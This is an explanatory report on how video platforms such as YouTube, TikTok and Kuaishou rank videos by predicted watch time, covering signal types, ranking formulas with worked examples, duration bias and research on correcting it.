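# Watch-time optimisation in video recommendation and its effect on viewing habits

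## What does a video recommender learn from its viewers?

A video recommender is software that chooses which videos a platform shows each person, and in what order. YouTube's home page, TikTok's For You feed and Facebook's Video tab each use one. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines recommenders in general as algorithms that pick which items from a large set a user will see.

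Watch-time optimisation means building a video recommender around watch time, the number of seconds or minutes a person spends watching a recommended video. The recommender predicts how long a person would watch each available video and favours those with longer predicted times. The platform then trains it on how long the person actually watched. Watch time is an appealing measure because people tend to leave videos that bore them. But people also watch videos they would not choose on reflection, and a recommender trained on watch time may recommend more of them.

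### One swipe

On a short-video app, one video fills the screen and a swipe brings up the next. The platform has only a moment to choose the next video from a stock far too large to examine one by one, so engineers build the recommender as a funnel that narrows the stock in stages. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the funnel into moderation, which removes videos that break the platform's rules, then candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

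*RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a log from early 2024 at Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video platform. The recommender's first stage retrieved 8,000 videos from around 100 million. Later models cut those to 3,000, then 500, 120 and 10, and the system sent six to the viewer's phone. Other platforms report cuts on a similar scale. Google says YouTube's first stage narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a light model selects about 1,000 videos and the system then scores the top 200.

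The first round of selection has to use little computation. A common method uses two small neural networks. One turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each video. The videos whose numbers are closest to the viewer's become the candidates, and slower, more accurate models run only on those.

Those later models predict how a viewer will respond to each remaining video. Facebook's system estimates how long the person will watch, whether they will pass 30 seconds, and how likely they are to like, share, comment on or hide the video. It bases these estimates mostly on earlier behaviour of the same sort: how often this person has watched videos of similar length for more than 30 seconds, which ones they left within three seconds, and how long other people spent on this one. The platform then uses its own formula to combine the predictions into a ranking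 score, which it uses to order the candidates for that viewer at that moment.

Re-ranking then adjusts the order for other purposes. TikTok replaces some top-scoring videos when too many of them are similar, for example because they use the same sound. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, such adjustments make commercial sense because a monotonous feed may hold people's attention better today but tire them in the long run.

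The app logs whether a viewer watches a recommended video and for how long. Kim and Lee (2026) give a sample record of a single view in *WATCHLENS*, an open platform for experiments on video recommendation. The viewer watched all 24.89 seconds of a video, so the completion rate (watch time divided by the video's length) was 1.0. The record also includes the video's position in the feed and the recommendation method in use. Commercial logs are far bigger, but Kuaishou's contains the same basic data on playing time and video length, along with likes, follows and comments.

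Training compares the model's prediction about this view with the logged outcome, then adjusts the model so that its next prediction for a similar viewer and video is more accurate. TikTok (2023) tells its users that every new interaction helps the system learn about their interests. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape the behaviour used to train later recommendations.

However, the log records viewers' responses to only a small share of candidate videos. Over 37 days, the Kuaishou researchers recorded 82 million videos at some stage of the recommendation funnel, and about 89% of them were never shown to anyone in the sample. The later stages typically train only on videos that people saw, so the system has no direct evidence of how viewers would have responded to the rest.

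A video recommender learns patterns that link viewers, videos and behaviour. Pandaily's *China's Next Wave* reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, describes its system in similar terms, as predicting what a viewer will do without judging whether a video is true or good.

### Implicit and explicit signals

Engagement is any recorded behaviour towards a video, such as watching, finishing, liking, commenting or sharing. Some of it is an implicit signal, which the system uses to infer interest without asking the viewer. Watch time is the main example, and a quick swipe away is another. An explicit signal is feedback the viewer gives deliberately, such as a like, a survey answer or a tap on "not interested".

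The line between explicit and implicit feedback is not always clear. Viewers write comments deliberately, but they address them to other people, and sometimes write them because a video made them furious. Researchers also draw the line in different places. A like usually counts as explicit, but *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) groups likes with watching and skipping as implicit behaviour and reserves "explicit" for questionnaire answers.

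Platforms lean on implicit signals mainly because they have so many more of them. VK, a Russian social network, has released a log of its short-video service that makes the imbalance easy to see. Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026), in *VK-LSVD*, count 40.8 billion exposures, each pairing one of 10 million people with one of almost 20 million videos, over six months. Every exposure has a watch time. Their totals work out as follows:

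| Signal in the VK log | Per 10,000 exposures |
|---|---|
| Watch time | 10,000 |
| Like | 287 |
| Comments opened | 118 |
| Share | 64 |
| Click on the creator's profile | 21 |
| Bookmark | 10 |
| Dislike | 3 |

The VK data averages about 4,000 videos, 117 likes and one dislike per person. But a small fraction of heavy users produces most of the activity, and many people will have pressed like only a handful of times. VK does not look like an outlier, since likes in the Kuaishou funnel log come to about 4.3% of the videos people saw.

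Viewers hardly ever tell the platform what they would rather not see (the bottom row of the table), so the recommender has to infer dislike from short watches. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper about YouTube Shorts, points out that a short watch may mean that the viewer had little interest, quickly got what they wanted, or was looking for something else. A long watch may mean enjoyment or just passive consumption.

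Survey answers are scarcer still. Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of those, so it gets fewer than one response per 10,000 views. Its researchers say the company asks so rarely because every question interrupts the viewer.

Watch time is also available from the first video, before a new user has liked or followed anything. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, contrast TikTok with social networks where new users begin by choosing whom to follow. TikTok's feed starts from implicit signals such as watch time, which they argue gives users less explicit control. TikTok does invite new users to pick categories such as pets or travel, but they can skip that step. People also differ a good deal in how freely they like videos, so a like can mean more from one person than from another. According to *Relative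 Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), watch time became the standard proxy for interest in short video because likes, comments and shares are scarce.

Watch time carries some information about what people value. When the Kuaishou researchers compared questionnaire answers with behaviour, they found that people who answered "Satisfied" had, on average, engaged with that video more than they usually did, and people who answered "Dissatisfied" had engaged less. These averages don't show how often behaviour and satisfaction differ, or for which videos. Some platforms already account for possible mismatches. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes a mixture of predictions, some based on behaviour and some on survey feedback.

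### Revealed and reflective preference

Suppose someone opens a video app to watch one eight-minute cooking lesson. The next clip shows two strangers arguing over a parking space, and forty minutes later the person is still watching arguments.

Revealed preference is what a person wants, as inferred from what they do. Reflective preference is what a person says they want to watch, or are glad to have watched, after thinking about it. Suppose someone spends forty minutes of an evening watching arguments and eight minutes watching a cookery lesson. Their viewing time suggests that they prefer arguments, but if a friend asks the next morning, they may well say that the lesson was worth the time and that they regret watching the arguments. A recommender trained on watch time learns from the viewing time and not from the later judgement, so it will raise its predictions for arguments.

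What viewers say the next morning about what they watched can be wrong. A viewer who regrets the clips may have had a miserable day and found them a decent way to stop thinking about it. People also misremember, and they give answers that flatter them. Many viewers look for arguments and are content to have found them. Still, what viewers prefer on reflection has the advantage, as a standard, of being their own preference. Formal models of the problem treat a viewer whose immediate and reflective preferences conflict as divided between an impulsive and a deliberate self.

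An explicit signal, such as a survey answer, does not necessarily show what a viewer would prefer on reflection. Kuaishou's questionnaire shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen while the video plays, once the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Viewers who swipe away before then never see it. Its designers wanted to measure the immediate experience rather than a person's longer-term interests or values. Someone watching their fourth argument video in a row could sincerely tap "Satisfied" and still regret the whole run at midnight. How closely a survey measures reflective preference depends a great deal on when viewers are asked and what they are asked about.

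### What "lower-quality" means

The worry about watch time is often described as a worry about low-quality video. Quality here depends on the viewer. A video is lower-quality for someone if, by their own considered judgement, they would rather have watched something else, or nothing. The parking-space argument is lower-quality for the would-be cook, but not for a neighbour who collects such clips and enjoys every one.

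Platforms and experts also judge videos in other ways. Instagram, for example, aims to show fewer short videos that are muted, blurry or low-resolution, or that have borders or watermarks. These criteria measure production quality, which can differ from a video's value to a particular viewer. Someone may treasure a blurry clip of a grandchild's first steps, and an expertly made documentary may disappoint a person who wanted to laugh. Ratings from a panel of critics would have the same limitation, because the critics wouldn't know what each viewer was hoping for.

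Whether a video is illegal or harmful is a separate question from whether viewers consider it low-quality. A viewer can wholeheartedly endorse a dangerous video and regret hours spent on harmless ones. Platforms deal with illegal and harmful content largely through moderation. TikTok removes videos that violate its rules and lets only those that pass moderation into the pool for the For You feed. Researchers cannot identify the videos that viewers consider lower-quality just by labelling the videos, so at some point they have to ask the viewers.

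### A changed feed, changed tastes and a worse-off viewer

Discussions of recommenders often fail to separate the claims that the feed changes, that the viewer's tastes change, and that the viewer ends up worse off. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Feed drift is a change over time in what the system shows a person. To establish it, researchers need a record of the recommendations and a comparison that separates the effect of the viewer's behaviour from that of new uploads and passing trends. They can get both from automated test accounts, which imitate viewers and log what the platform shows them. But feed drift by itself reveals little about anyone's tastes. A newcomer to TikTok who picks no categories starts with a general selection of popular videos. If that person has loved sailing for twenty years, the feed may soon fill with boats because the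 system has gathered more data about them, even though their interest in sailing has not changed.

Preference drift is a change over time in what a person wants. It can occur with or without feed drift, and longer viewing does not establish it, because what people watch depends on what they are shown. Kim and Lee's experiment illustrates this. Thirty university students used their platform, which held 1,000 popular short videos in five categories, for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The researchers varied only the list of suggestions beside the playing video. For two days the list showed only videos from the current video's category, and for two days it drew evenly on all five categories. Half the students saw the two versions in the opposite order.

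With the same-category list, the median time on a single video rose from 34.0 to 44.8 seconds, and the median session length rose from about 12 minutes to about 18. The study was small, and the students clicked on suggestions instead of swiping as they would in a normal short-video app. Even so, their behaviour changed substantially with the recommendations. A lasting change of taste is a poor explanation, since each student tried both versions and the order varied. To detect such a change, a study would have to measure what people want independently of their current feed. For example, it could randomly assign people to different feeds for a period and offer them the same choice of videos before and after.

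A viewing log can't establish whether a viewer is worse off. That requires the viewer's own judgement, or another measure such as lost sleep, and a comparison with what they would otherwise have watched or done. A viewer whose feed led them to chess has undergone preference drift and may be delighted about it. Viewers can also be worse off without either kind of drift, for example if they have spent many evenings over three years watching the same arguments and regretting it.

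## How do YouTube and TikTok turn watching, finishing and liking into a ranking?

Platforms rank videos using viewing logs, so their engineers must decide which recorded behaviours count and how much. YouTube relied mainly on clicks until 2012, when it switched to watch time. Both YouTube and TikTok have since described systems that predict several kinds of behaviour and combine the predictions into one ranking score.

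### From clicks to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team cared most about views. They trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. Goodrow recounts in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) that the team then found viewers often hopped from one video to the next without finishing any.

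Misleading thumbnails were part of the cause. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch landing and find a man in his living room talking about the punch. They would leave and try another video, then perhaps a third. The recommender counted each failed attempt as a view, so its results improved while the viewer grew more annoyed.

Viewers click on a video before they have seen any of it, so a click reflects their reaction to the title and thumbnail, which the uploader chooses. Ranking by clicks therefore rewards uploaders for attractive titles and thumbnails, whether or not the video matches them.

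On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20% in a single day. Uploaders rang the company to say that something must have broken, and one told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. But just as many people were visiting the site, and they were watching for longer. Business Insider, citing the trade magazine Adweek, reports that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute the year before.

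In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube told uploaders that it now favoured suggestions that would increase a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on the videos that followed. Some uploaders had been shortening their videos to raise the completion rate. YouTube warned them that this would not help, because it was optimising for a video's contribution to a longer viewing session. It added that padding a video might not help either, since people leave a comedy sketch that drags on.

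YouTube also argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and it acknowledged that longer viewing brings in more revenue. Its evidence that they are happier was weak. Watch time does show a failure that clicks don't, since someone who abandons a video after five seconds has probably not got what they came for. However, the rise in watch time after March 2012 mostly shows that the recommender was meeting its new target, just as views had risen when clicks were the target.

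### Expected watch time as odds

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) explains how YouTube ranked videos by predicted watch time. YouTube has since adopted a more complex ranker, but the earlier method is still useful as history because its mathematics is public and simple enough to check by hand.

The YouTube engineers wanted to estimate expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail to someone. Most impressions lead to no click and so no watch time, while a few lead to very long views. Ordinary regression, which fits a numerical outcome directly, handles such lopsided data badly. They instead adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a viewer clicks. It estimates the odds of an outcome, which are the probability that it happens divided by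 the probability that it does not.

Suppose a video has N impressions and k clicks. If every impression counts once, the odds of a click are k / (N − k). The engineers changed the counting. An impression without a click still counted once, but an impression with a click counted in proportion to the time the person then watched. If all the clicks together led to T minutes of viewing, the odds become:

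weighted odds = T / (N − k)

The average watch time per impression is T / N, which has a slightly different denominator. Write p for the click rate, k / N. Then N − k equals N × (1 − p), and:

T / (N − k) = (T / N) × 1 / (1 − p)

The weighted odds are therefore the average watch time multiplied by 1 / (1 − p). When few people click, p is close to zero and the multiplier is close to one, so the odds are a good estimate of average watch time.

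If 1,000 impressions lead to 20 clicks and each of those viewers watches for five minutes, total viewing is 100 minutes. The ordinary odds of a click are 20/980, or about 0.020. Weighting each click by minutes watched gives odds of 100/980, or about 0.102. The true average is 100/1,000, or 0.100 minutes per impression, so the weighted odds overestimate it by about 2%.

The same reasoning applies to individual predictions. The model uses information about a viewer and a video to estimate the weighted odds for that pair. It outputs the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube applied the exponential function to recover the odds, which it could read as expected watch time and use to rank the candidates.

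A second invented video shows the effect on misleading thumbnails. It also gets 1,000 impressions, but its lurid thumbnail attracts 60 clicks, and viewers leave after half a minute. Total viewing is 30 minutes, so the weighted odds are 30/940, or 0.032. A ranker based on clicks would put this video well ahead of the first one, while the watch-time ranker gives it less than a third of the first one's score.

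The estimate gets worse as clicks become more common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a technical blog post that works through the derivation, tests the estimate on 100,000 simulated impressions. With a click rate of 0.1%, the true average and the model's estimate were both about 0.058. With a click rate of 50%, the true average was 6.3 and the estimate was 12.6, twice as high, as the multiplier 1 / (1 − 0.5) predicts.

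This error favours videos that attract clicks. If two videos have the same expected watch time, the one with the higher click rate gets the higher score. At the click rates in the example above, 2% and 6%, the advantage is only about 4%, so it would rarely be enough to keep a misleading video high in the ranking. It would matter a great deal on a page where people clicked on half of what they saw.

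Engineers can also cause this problem when they prepare the training data. They often discard most of the impressions without clicks because there are so many. If they kept only 20 of the 980 in the example, the weighted odds would be 100/20, or 5, which is far above the true average. Counting each of those 20 impressions 49 times restores the denominator of 980. In the blog post's test on simulated data with a 1% click rate, a correction of this kind gave an estimate of 0.609 against a true average of 0.602.

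The method does not transfer directly to a feed like TikTok's, where each video plays automatically. If every impression counts as a click, N − k is zero and the odds are undefined. According to the blog post, engineers have adapted the technique to such feeds by replacing the click with a rarer event, such as watching past a threshold.

The 2016 method was narrower than YouTube's stated aim in 2012. It predicted the watch time from one impression and left out what the person did afterwards, so ten minutes of a video that made someone close the app would count for more than three minutes of one that led to another hour of viewing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the later results of its choices, is one way to optimise for longer sessions directly. The 2016 method also made no use of likes, so five minutes of watching counted the same whether or not the viewer enjoyed the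 video.

### Several predictions, one score

By 2019 Google's engineers were predicting watching and liking separately. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that ranks the suggestions shown alongside the video a person is watching. It scores a few hundred candidate videos, making several predictions about each.

The engineers sorted these predictions into two groups. Engagement objectives include whether the viewer will click and how much they will then engage with the video. Satisfaction objectives include whether they will like the video and what rating they would give the recommendation, so satisfaction surveys could be used as a training target. (The 2019 paper uses "engagement" more narrowly than this report, which also counts likes.) The engineers' reason, reproduced in Wikibase Personal data's *Recommending What Video to Watch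 Next*, was that no single behaviour, such as clicking or commenting, reflects a video's true usefulness to the viewer.

One neural network makes all the predictions, so patterns it learns for one can help with another. For example, a person's interest in cookery helps to predict both whether they will watch a recipe video and whether they will like it. But the predictions can also interfere with each other, because a feature that goes with long viewing may have little to do with likes, or even go with fewer of them.

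The engineers handled this with a design called Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts. It contains several small sub-networks, called "experts", that specialise in different aspects of the input. Each prediction has its own gate, learned from data, which sets how much that prediction draws on each expert. The watch-time and like predictions can therefore share one expert while also relying on different ones.

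The last step is to combine the predictions into one ranking score, using weights that the engineers set by hand and did not publish. Elfrink (2019) points out in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* that the engineers did not define the exact objective function either.

It makes sense to set these weights by hand. Training can improve a prediction of watch time because the log later records how long the person watched, but no log records how many minutes of viewing a like is worth. Engineers can test different weights on live traffic, but they still have to choose a measure for comparing the results, and that choice reflects what the company wants from its feed.

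Saying that a ranker includes "satisfaction" doesn't show how much satisfaction affects the ranking unless the weights are also known. If the weight on predicted likes is tiny, the ranker will order videos almost exactly as a pure watch-time ranker would. A large weight might produce quite a different feed, even though a diagram of the two systems would look the same.

Zhao and colleagues also dealt with position bias, the tendency of people to click on a video because it is near the top of the list. Suppose the same video gets clicks from 8% of viewers in the first slot and 2% in the tenth. A model that ignores position will overrate whatever was in the first slot. The ranker will then put that video at the top again, creating a small feedback loop in which the video collects more clicks and the next round of training seems to confirm the mistake.

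To correct for this, they added a second, much simpler network, which they called a shallow tower. It takes in the video's position and other information related to this bias, and produces a single number that is added to the main network's prediction during training. The tower can then account for the clicks that came from the video's position, which leaves the main network to estimate the video's own appeal. New candidates don't have a position yet, so the ranker has to score them without one.

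The correction adjusts only for where a video appeared, so the ranker still lacks evidence about videos that people never saw. The engineers described how to reduce such biases efficiently as an open question.

### TikTok's simplified formula

TikTok has never published a comparable engineering account of the For You feed, but an employee gave the New York Times an internal document explaining it. Ben Smith wrote about the document in a December 2021 article, *How TikTok reads your mind*. The document listed four goals for the system: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm* traces the document to TikTok's engineering team in Beijing.

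Gizmodo reported at the time that a TikTok spokesperson had confirmed that the document was authentic and said that its purpose was to explain the system to less technical staff. It included this formula for scoring a video:

Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

The Times did not define the terms. *What makes TikTok tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, offers a plausible reading. In this reading, P is the predicted probability that this viewer will like, comment on or play the video. E is the estimated time they will spend watching it. V is the value TikTok places on each outcome, used as a weight. Gizmodo took the first terms to be the number of likes and comments a video already has. The DeepLearning.AI reading fits better with TikTok's public account, in which the system estimates how likely each viewer is to interact with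 a video and then combines the estimates.

On that reading, each product is an expected value. If TikTok values a like at 10 points and a viewer has a 3% chance of liking a video, the like term adds 0.3 points to the video's score.

The example below uses invented weights and predictions to score two videos for one viewer. One is a short cookery clip that people tend to like, and the other is a clip of an argument that people watch for longer. The example scores each video twice, changing only the weight on playtime.

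| Term | Invented weight | Cookery clip | Argument clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 0.10 × 10 = 1.00 | 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 |
| Comment | 20 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 |
| Play | 1 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 |
| Playtime, lower weight | 0.02 per second | 20 × 0.02 = 0.40 | 40 × 0.02 = 0.80 |
| **Total with lower weight** | | **2.50** | **2.40** |
| Playtime, higher weight | 0.05 per second | 20 × 0.05 = 1.00 | 40 × 0.05 = 2.00 |
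| **Total with higher weight** | | **3.10** | **3.60** |

The cookery clip ranks above the argument at the lower weight and below it at the higher weight. The order changes at 0.025 points per second, where the argument's extra 20 seconds make up for the half point it loses on the other terms. Somebody at the company has changed the ranking by deciding that a second of viewing is worth more, while the viewer and the predictions about what the viewer will do have stayed the same.

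According to the document, the formula is a highly simplified version of the real equation, which is much more complicated but follows the same logic. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document, found it short on detail about how TikTok makes its predictions. FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes him describing the approach as "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He credited TikTok's edge to enormous amounts of data and highly engaged users, in a setting where people are happy to let an algorithm choose for them.

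According to the document, as reported in Smith's article and quoted by Gizmodo, TikTok's ultimate goal was to add daily active users, and it had chosen to optimise for retention (whether people come back) and time spent. It would make sense for the company to choose weights that serve those goals, but the published extracts do not explain how it set them.

The simplified formula has no term for finishing a video, but TikTok's public description of its system lists finishing among the outcomes it predicts, along with skipping, adding to favourites, following the creator, tapping the soundtrack, marking the video "not interested" and spending a certain amount of time on it. The system uses the videos a person has finished as evidence of their interests. It also predicts how likely they are to finish the next one, and that prediction can count towards the video's score.

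Adding a term for finishing could reverse the invented ranking again. Suppose the viewer has a 60% chance of finishing the 25-second cookery clip and a 10% chance of finishing the two-minute argument. If finishing is worth 2 points, the cookery clip gains 1.20 and the argument 0.20. The cookery clip now wins by 4.30 to 3.80, even with the higher weight on playtime. Counting seconds tends to favour longer videos, a distortion known as duration bias, while counting finishes can favour shorter ones.

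TikTok has given a few hints about how it weights different signals. According to The Independent, the company says that finishing a longer video is one of the strongest indicators of interest and counts for more than factors such as location. TikTok has also said that it gives device and account settings, such as language and country, less weight than other factors. Neither statement specifies how much a finish counts compared with a like, or how much either counts compared with another ten seconds of viewing.

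### What the companies disclose now

YouTube now uses an adapted large language model, described in *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), to find candidate videos, both long and short. The system gives each video a Semantic ID, a short sequence of codes derived from the video's content. Training also pushes videos that people often watch together towards similar codes. The model then uses a person's viewing history to generate the codes of videos they might watch next, much as a language model generates the next words of a sentence.

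The viewing history includes how long the person watched each video and a "watch ratio", which appears to be the completion rate. For the final stage of training, the engineers use videos that people clicked on and weight each click by a "handcrafted reward signal". To save computation, they apply the weights by choosing training examples according to the reward and then counting the chosen examples equally, so a click with four times the reward of another would be four times as likely to appear in the training data.

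This resembles the 2016 method, which also weighted each click by what followed. The 2016 weight was watch time, but He and colleagues give no formula for their reward and say only that it should align with the user's experience. Their model also works at the retrieval stage, so its training reward may not match the weights YouTube uses to rank the candidates.

The ranking stage still makes several predictions. In *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, Gilmer, Wei and colleagues (2023) tried to stop the training of one such YouTube ranker from breaking down as the model grew. In *Tokens are All You Need*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a compact way of giving YouTube's multitask ranker information about the content of videos. Their live tests measured "Online Satisfied Engagement", a proprietary metric that combines prolonged watch time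 with positive interactions such as likes and saves. The change raised this metric by 0.80% on the page where people watch videos.

The name suggests that YouTube looks for more than viewing time. But a combined measure can rise because people watch longer, even if they like fewer videos, and the researchers do not report the parts separately. The measure is also for comparing versions of the system across many users, and the ranking score may use different inputs and weights.

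In an interview on YouTube's channel for creators on 1 September 2026, Todd Beaupré, the company's senior director of growth and discovery, said that no metric was a good indicator of value on its own (PPC Land, *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*). He said the aim is long-term value to the user, which YouTube measures by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered value. YouTube does not want to assume that all viewing time is valuable, he said, because someone might stay with a video for a payoff that never comes. This is a retreat from the company's 2012 argument that more viewing was a sign of happier viewers.

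Beaupré also said that the weights vary between people, and for the same person at different times. For example, time spent may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give. In terms of the TikTok formula, each V would depend on the viewer, the device and the moment, so two people with identical predictions could see the same videos in a different order. Beaupré gave no figures, and his interviewer was also a YouTube employee.

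YouTube still uses watch time per impression, the quantity behind the 2016 method, for other purposes. PPC Land reports that since December 2025 creators have been able to test different titles for a video, with YouTube using this measure to pick the winner. YouTube is also still changing the signals it collects, and in June 2026 it replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its short-video feed, with a heart.

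On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American service, which has about 200 million users. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, kept a 19.9% stake. The Tech Portal's *Oracle-led group to take control of TikTok US operations* (2026) reports that the venture will manage the recommendation algorithm, data storage and content moderation. Jacobs's *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban* reports that ByteDance will lease the algorithm to the venture, which will retrain it only on data from American users.

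BGR's *TikTok In America Is Now US-Owned With Major Changes Coming* (2026) adds that the venture's stated duties include testing and updating the algorithm, and that some of what American users see may change. Retraining would change the predictions, because the model would learn from different people, but it would not necessarily change the values the company assigns to a like or a second of viewing. None of these accounts of the deal mentions those values, so it is unclear from them whether the American feed weighs behaviour differently from the feed elsewhere.

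The weights that YouTube and TikTok use today are not public. Even a platform that publishes its recommendation code can withhold the weights, as X (formerly Twitter) did in January 2026, according to PPC Land.

A list of weights would also be hard to interpret on its own. In the invented example, playtime has the smallest weight in the table, 0.05 per second, but contributes more than half of the argument clip's 3.60 points. This is because playtime runs to tens of seconds, while the chance of a like is a small fraction of one. To work out how much watch time influences a real feed, an outsider would need both the weights and the range of predictions they multiply.

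## What does watch time measure, and what does it miss?

The playtime predictions in a ranking score come from logs of past views, in which watch times are unevenly spread. *Hierarchical Exponential—Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues, 2026) charts watch times on VK's short-video service. There is a large peak near zero, from people who swiped away almost at once, and a long tail from the few who stayed far longer than most. Between them are smaller peaks from people who watched part of a video, finished it or let it play again.

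Watch times for finished views peak at the video's length, so this peak is clearest when all the videos are equally long. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) examined 30-second videos on Kuaishou and WeChat and found one peak near zero and another at 30 seconds, with few people stopping in the middle.

Average watch time can hide very different viewing patterns. If half the viewers leave a 30-second video after two seconds and the other half finish it, the average is 16 seconds, although no viewer stopped there. A video that everyone abandons after 16 seconds has the same average. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond a Scalar* that a recommender loses useful information when it passes on only one expected watch time. Their system estimates the chances of an early exit, a partial view, a completion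 and an "overplay", which they define as watching for more than 110% of the video's length.

Overplay, or watch time longer than the video itself, can reflect enthusiasm, but it can also come from an unattended phone, because many apps loop a video until the viewer swipes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish deliberate replays from automatic looping in their data.

The two peaks also make individual views hard to predict. Before a video starts, it is often unclear whether the viewer will skip or finish it, so the system predicts a watch time somewhere in between. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *DADF* that Kuaishou's predictor overestimated the length of short views and underestimated that of long ones. They acknowledge that some of this error may be impossible to remove.

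### How a video's length distorts the comparison

Suppose someone watches a 15-second clip to the end and leaves a 300-second video after 30 seconds. The longer video scores twice as high on watch time (30 seconds against 15), but the clip scores ten times as high on completion rate (100% against 10%).

Neither measure shows which video the person preferred, since they may have left the long one because they were bored or because they had already learned what they wanted to know.

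*DVR* (Zheng, Yi and colleagues, 2022) found duration bias in both directions in data from WeChat's video service, with longer videos having a higher average watch time but a lower average completion rate.

They then trained seven recommendation models to predict watch time on the same data. The models exaggerated the pattern, overestimating watch time for long videos and underestimating it for short ones. Videos of 60 seconds, the longest in the data, made up 52.3% of one model's recommendations, while videos shorter than 20 seconds made up less than 1.5%.

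Zheng and colleagues also tried recommending the longest videos to everyone. This produced 98% as much watch time as the best personalised model. The personalised models did little to spare people unwanted videos. Compared with a random selection, their recommendations included only 7% to 9% fewer videos that the viewer had abandoned within two seconds. Total watch time can therefore be a poor measure of how well a recommender has matched videos to people.

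The feedback loop can make this worse, because a model that shows more long videos also collects more training data about them. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, report that Kuaishou's recommendations shifted steadily towards longer videos over 11 months, and attribute this to the platform's pursuit of watch time. That explanation is reasonable, but their chart shows only changes in how often people saw videos of each length, so some of the shift could have come from people uploading longer videos.

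### Comparing a view with similar views

Researchers have tried to correct for length by comparing each view with other people's views of similar videos. Zhan and colleagues assume that length affects the data in two ways. People spend longer on longer videos, which a good prediction should take into account. But length also influences which videos the system shows, and they want to remove this effect.

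The method sorts past views by video length into groups with equal numbers of views. Within each group, it replaces each watch time with its rank, which is the share of views in the group that lasted no longer. A single model learns to predict these ranks for all the groups. To score a new video, the system predicts the rank of the viewer's watch time and looks up the watch time at that rank in the video's length group.

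In the example above, the finished clip might rank at 0.95 among short videos, while 30 seconds of the long video might rank at only 0.45 in its group. A model trained on these ranks would score the clip higher, reflecting the viewer's unusually strong response to it. However, the last step converts the ranks back into seconds, so the clip's 0.95 becomes 15 seconds and the long video's 0.45 becomes 30. The correction improves watch-time predictions, but a system that ranks videos by those predictions still counts every second equally and puts the long video first.

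On 1.35 billion Kuaishou views, the method, with videos split into 30 groups by length, correctly ranked about 71.5% of pairs of views by watch time, compared with 68.4% for a model that predicted seconds directly. Kuaishou then tested it live for 24 hours on 5% of its users, more than 15 million people. Watch time rose by 0.746%, compared with the company's typical improvement of about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly.

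The same test included a version of YouTube's 2016 method, adapted for a feed without clicks. It raised watch time by only 0.184% but likes by 1.012%, a larger increase in likes than the researchers would have expected by chance. The system that raised watch time the most was not the one that raised likes the most, but one day of data can't establish which system viewers were happier with.

Zheng and colleagues keep the comparison with similar videos all the way to the final ranking. Their measure, watch-time gain, is:

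watch-time gain = (watch time − average for videos of similar length) / standard deviation for videos of similar length

The standard deviation measures how widely the watch times in a group vary. Suppose people watch 15-second clips for 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and 300-second videos for 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A clip watched to the end scores (15 − 10) / 4, or 1.25. A long video watched for 30 seconds scores (30 − 60) / 50, or −0.6, so the clip ranks first.

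The order can reverse if other viewers have different habits. If nearly everyone finishes 15-second clips, the average watch time might be 13 seconds, and with the same standard deviation the clip would score only 0.5. If most people also quit five-minute videos quickly, averaging 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, then watching for 30 seconds would score 1.0. Watch-time gain measures whether someone watched longer than is usual for a video of that length, but the usual watch time may itself be longer than people would like.

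To keep video length from affecting the model's scores again, the researchers removed it from the inputs. They also trained a second model to guess each video's length from those scores, and penalised the first model whenever the guesses were accurate. Training a model to predict watch-time gain instead of watch time reduced the share of recommendations going to 60-second videos from 52.3% to about 18.5%.

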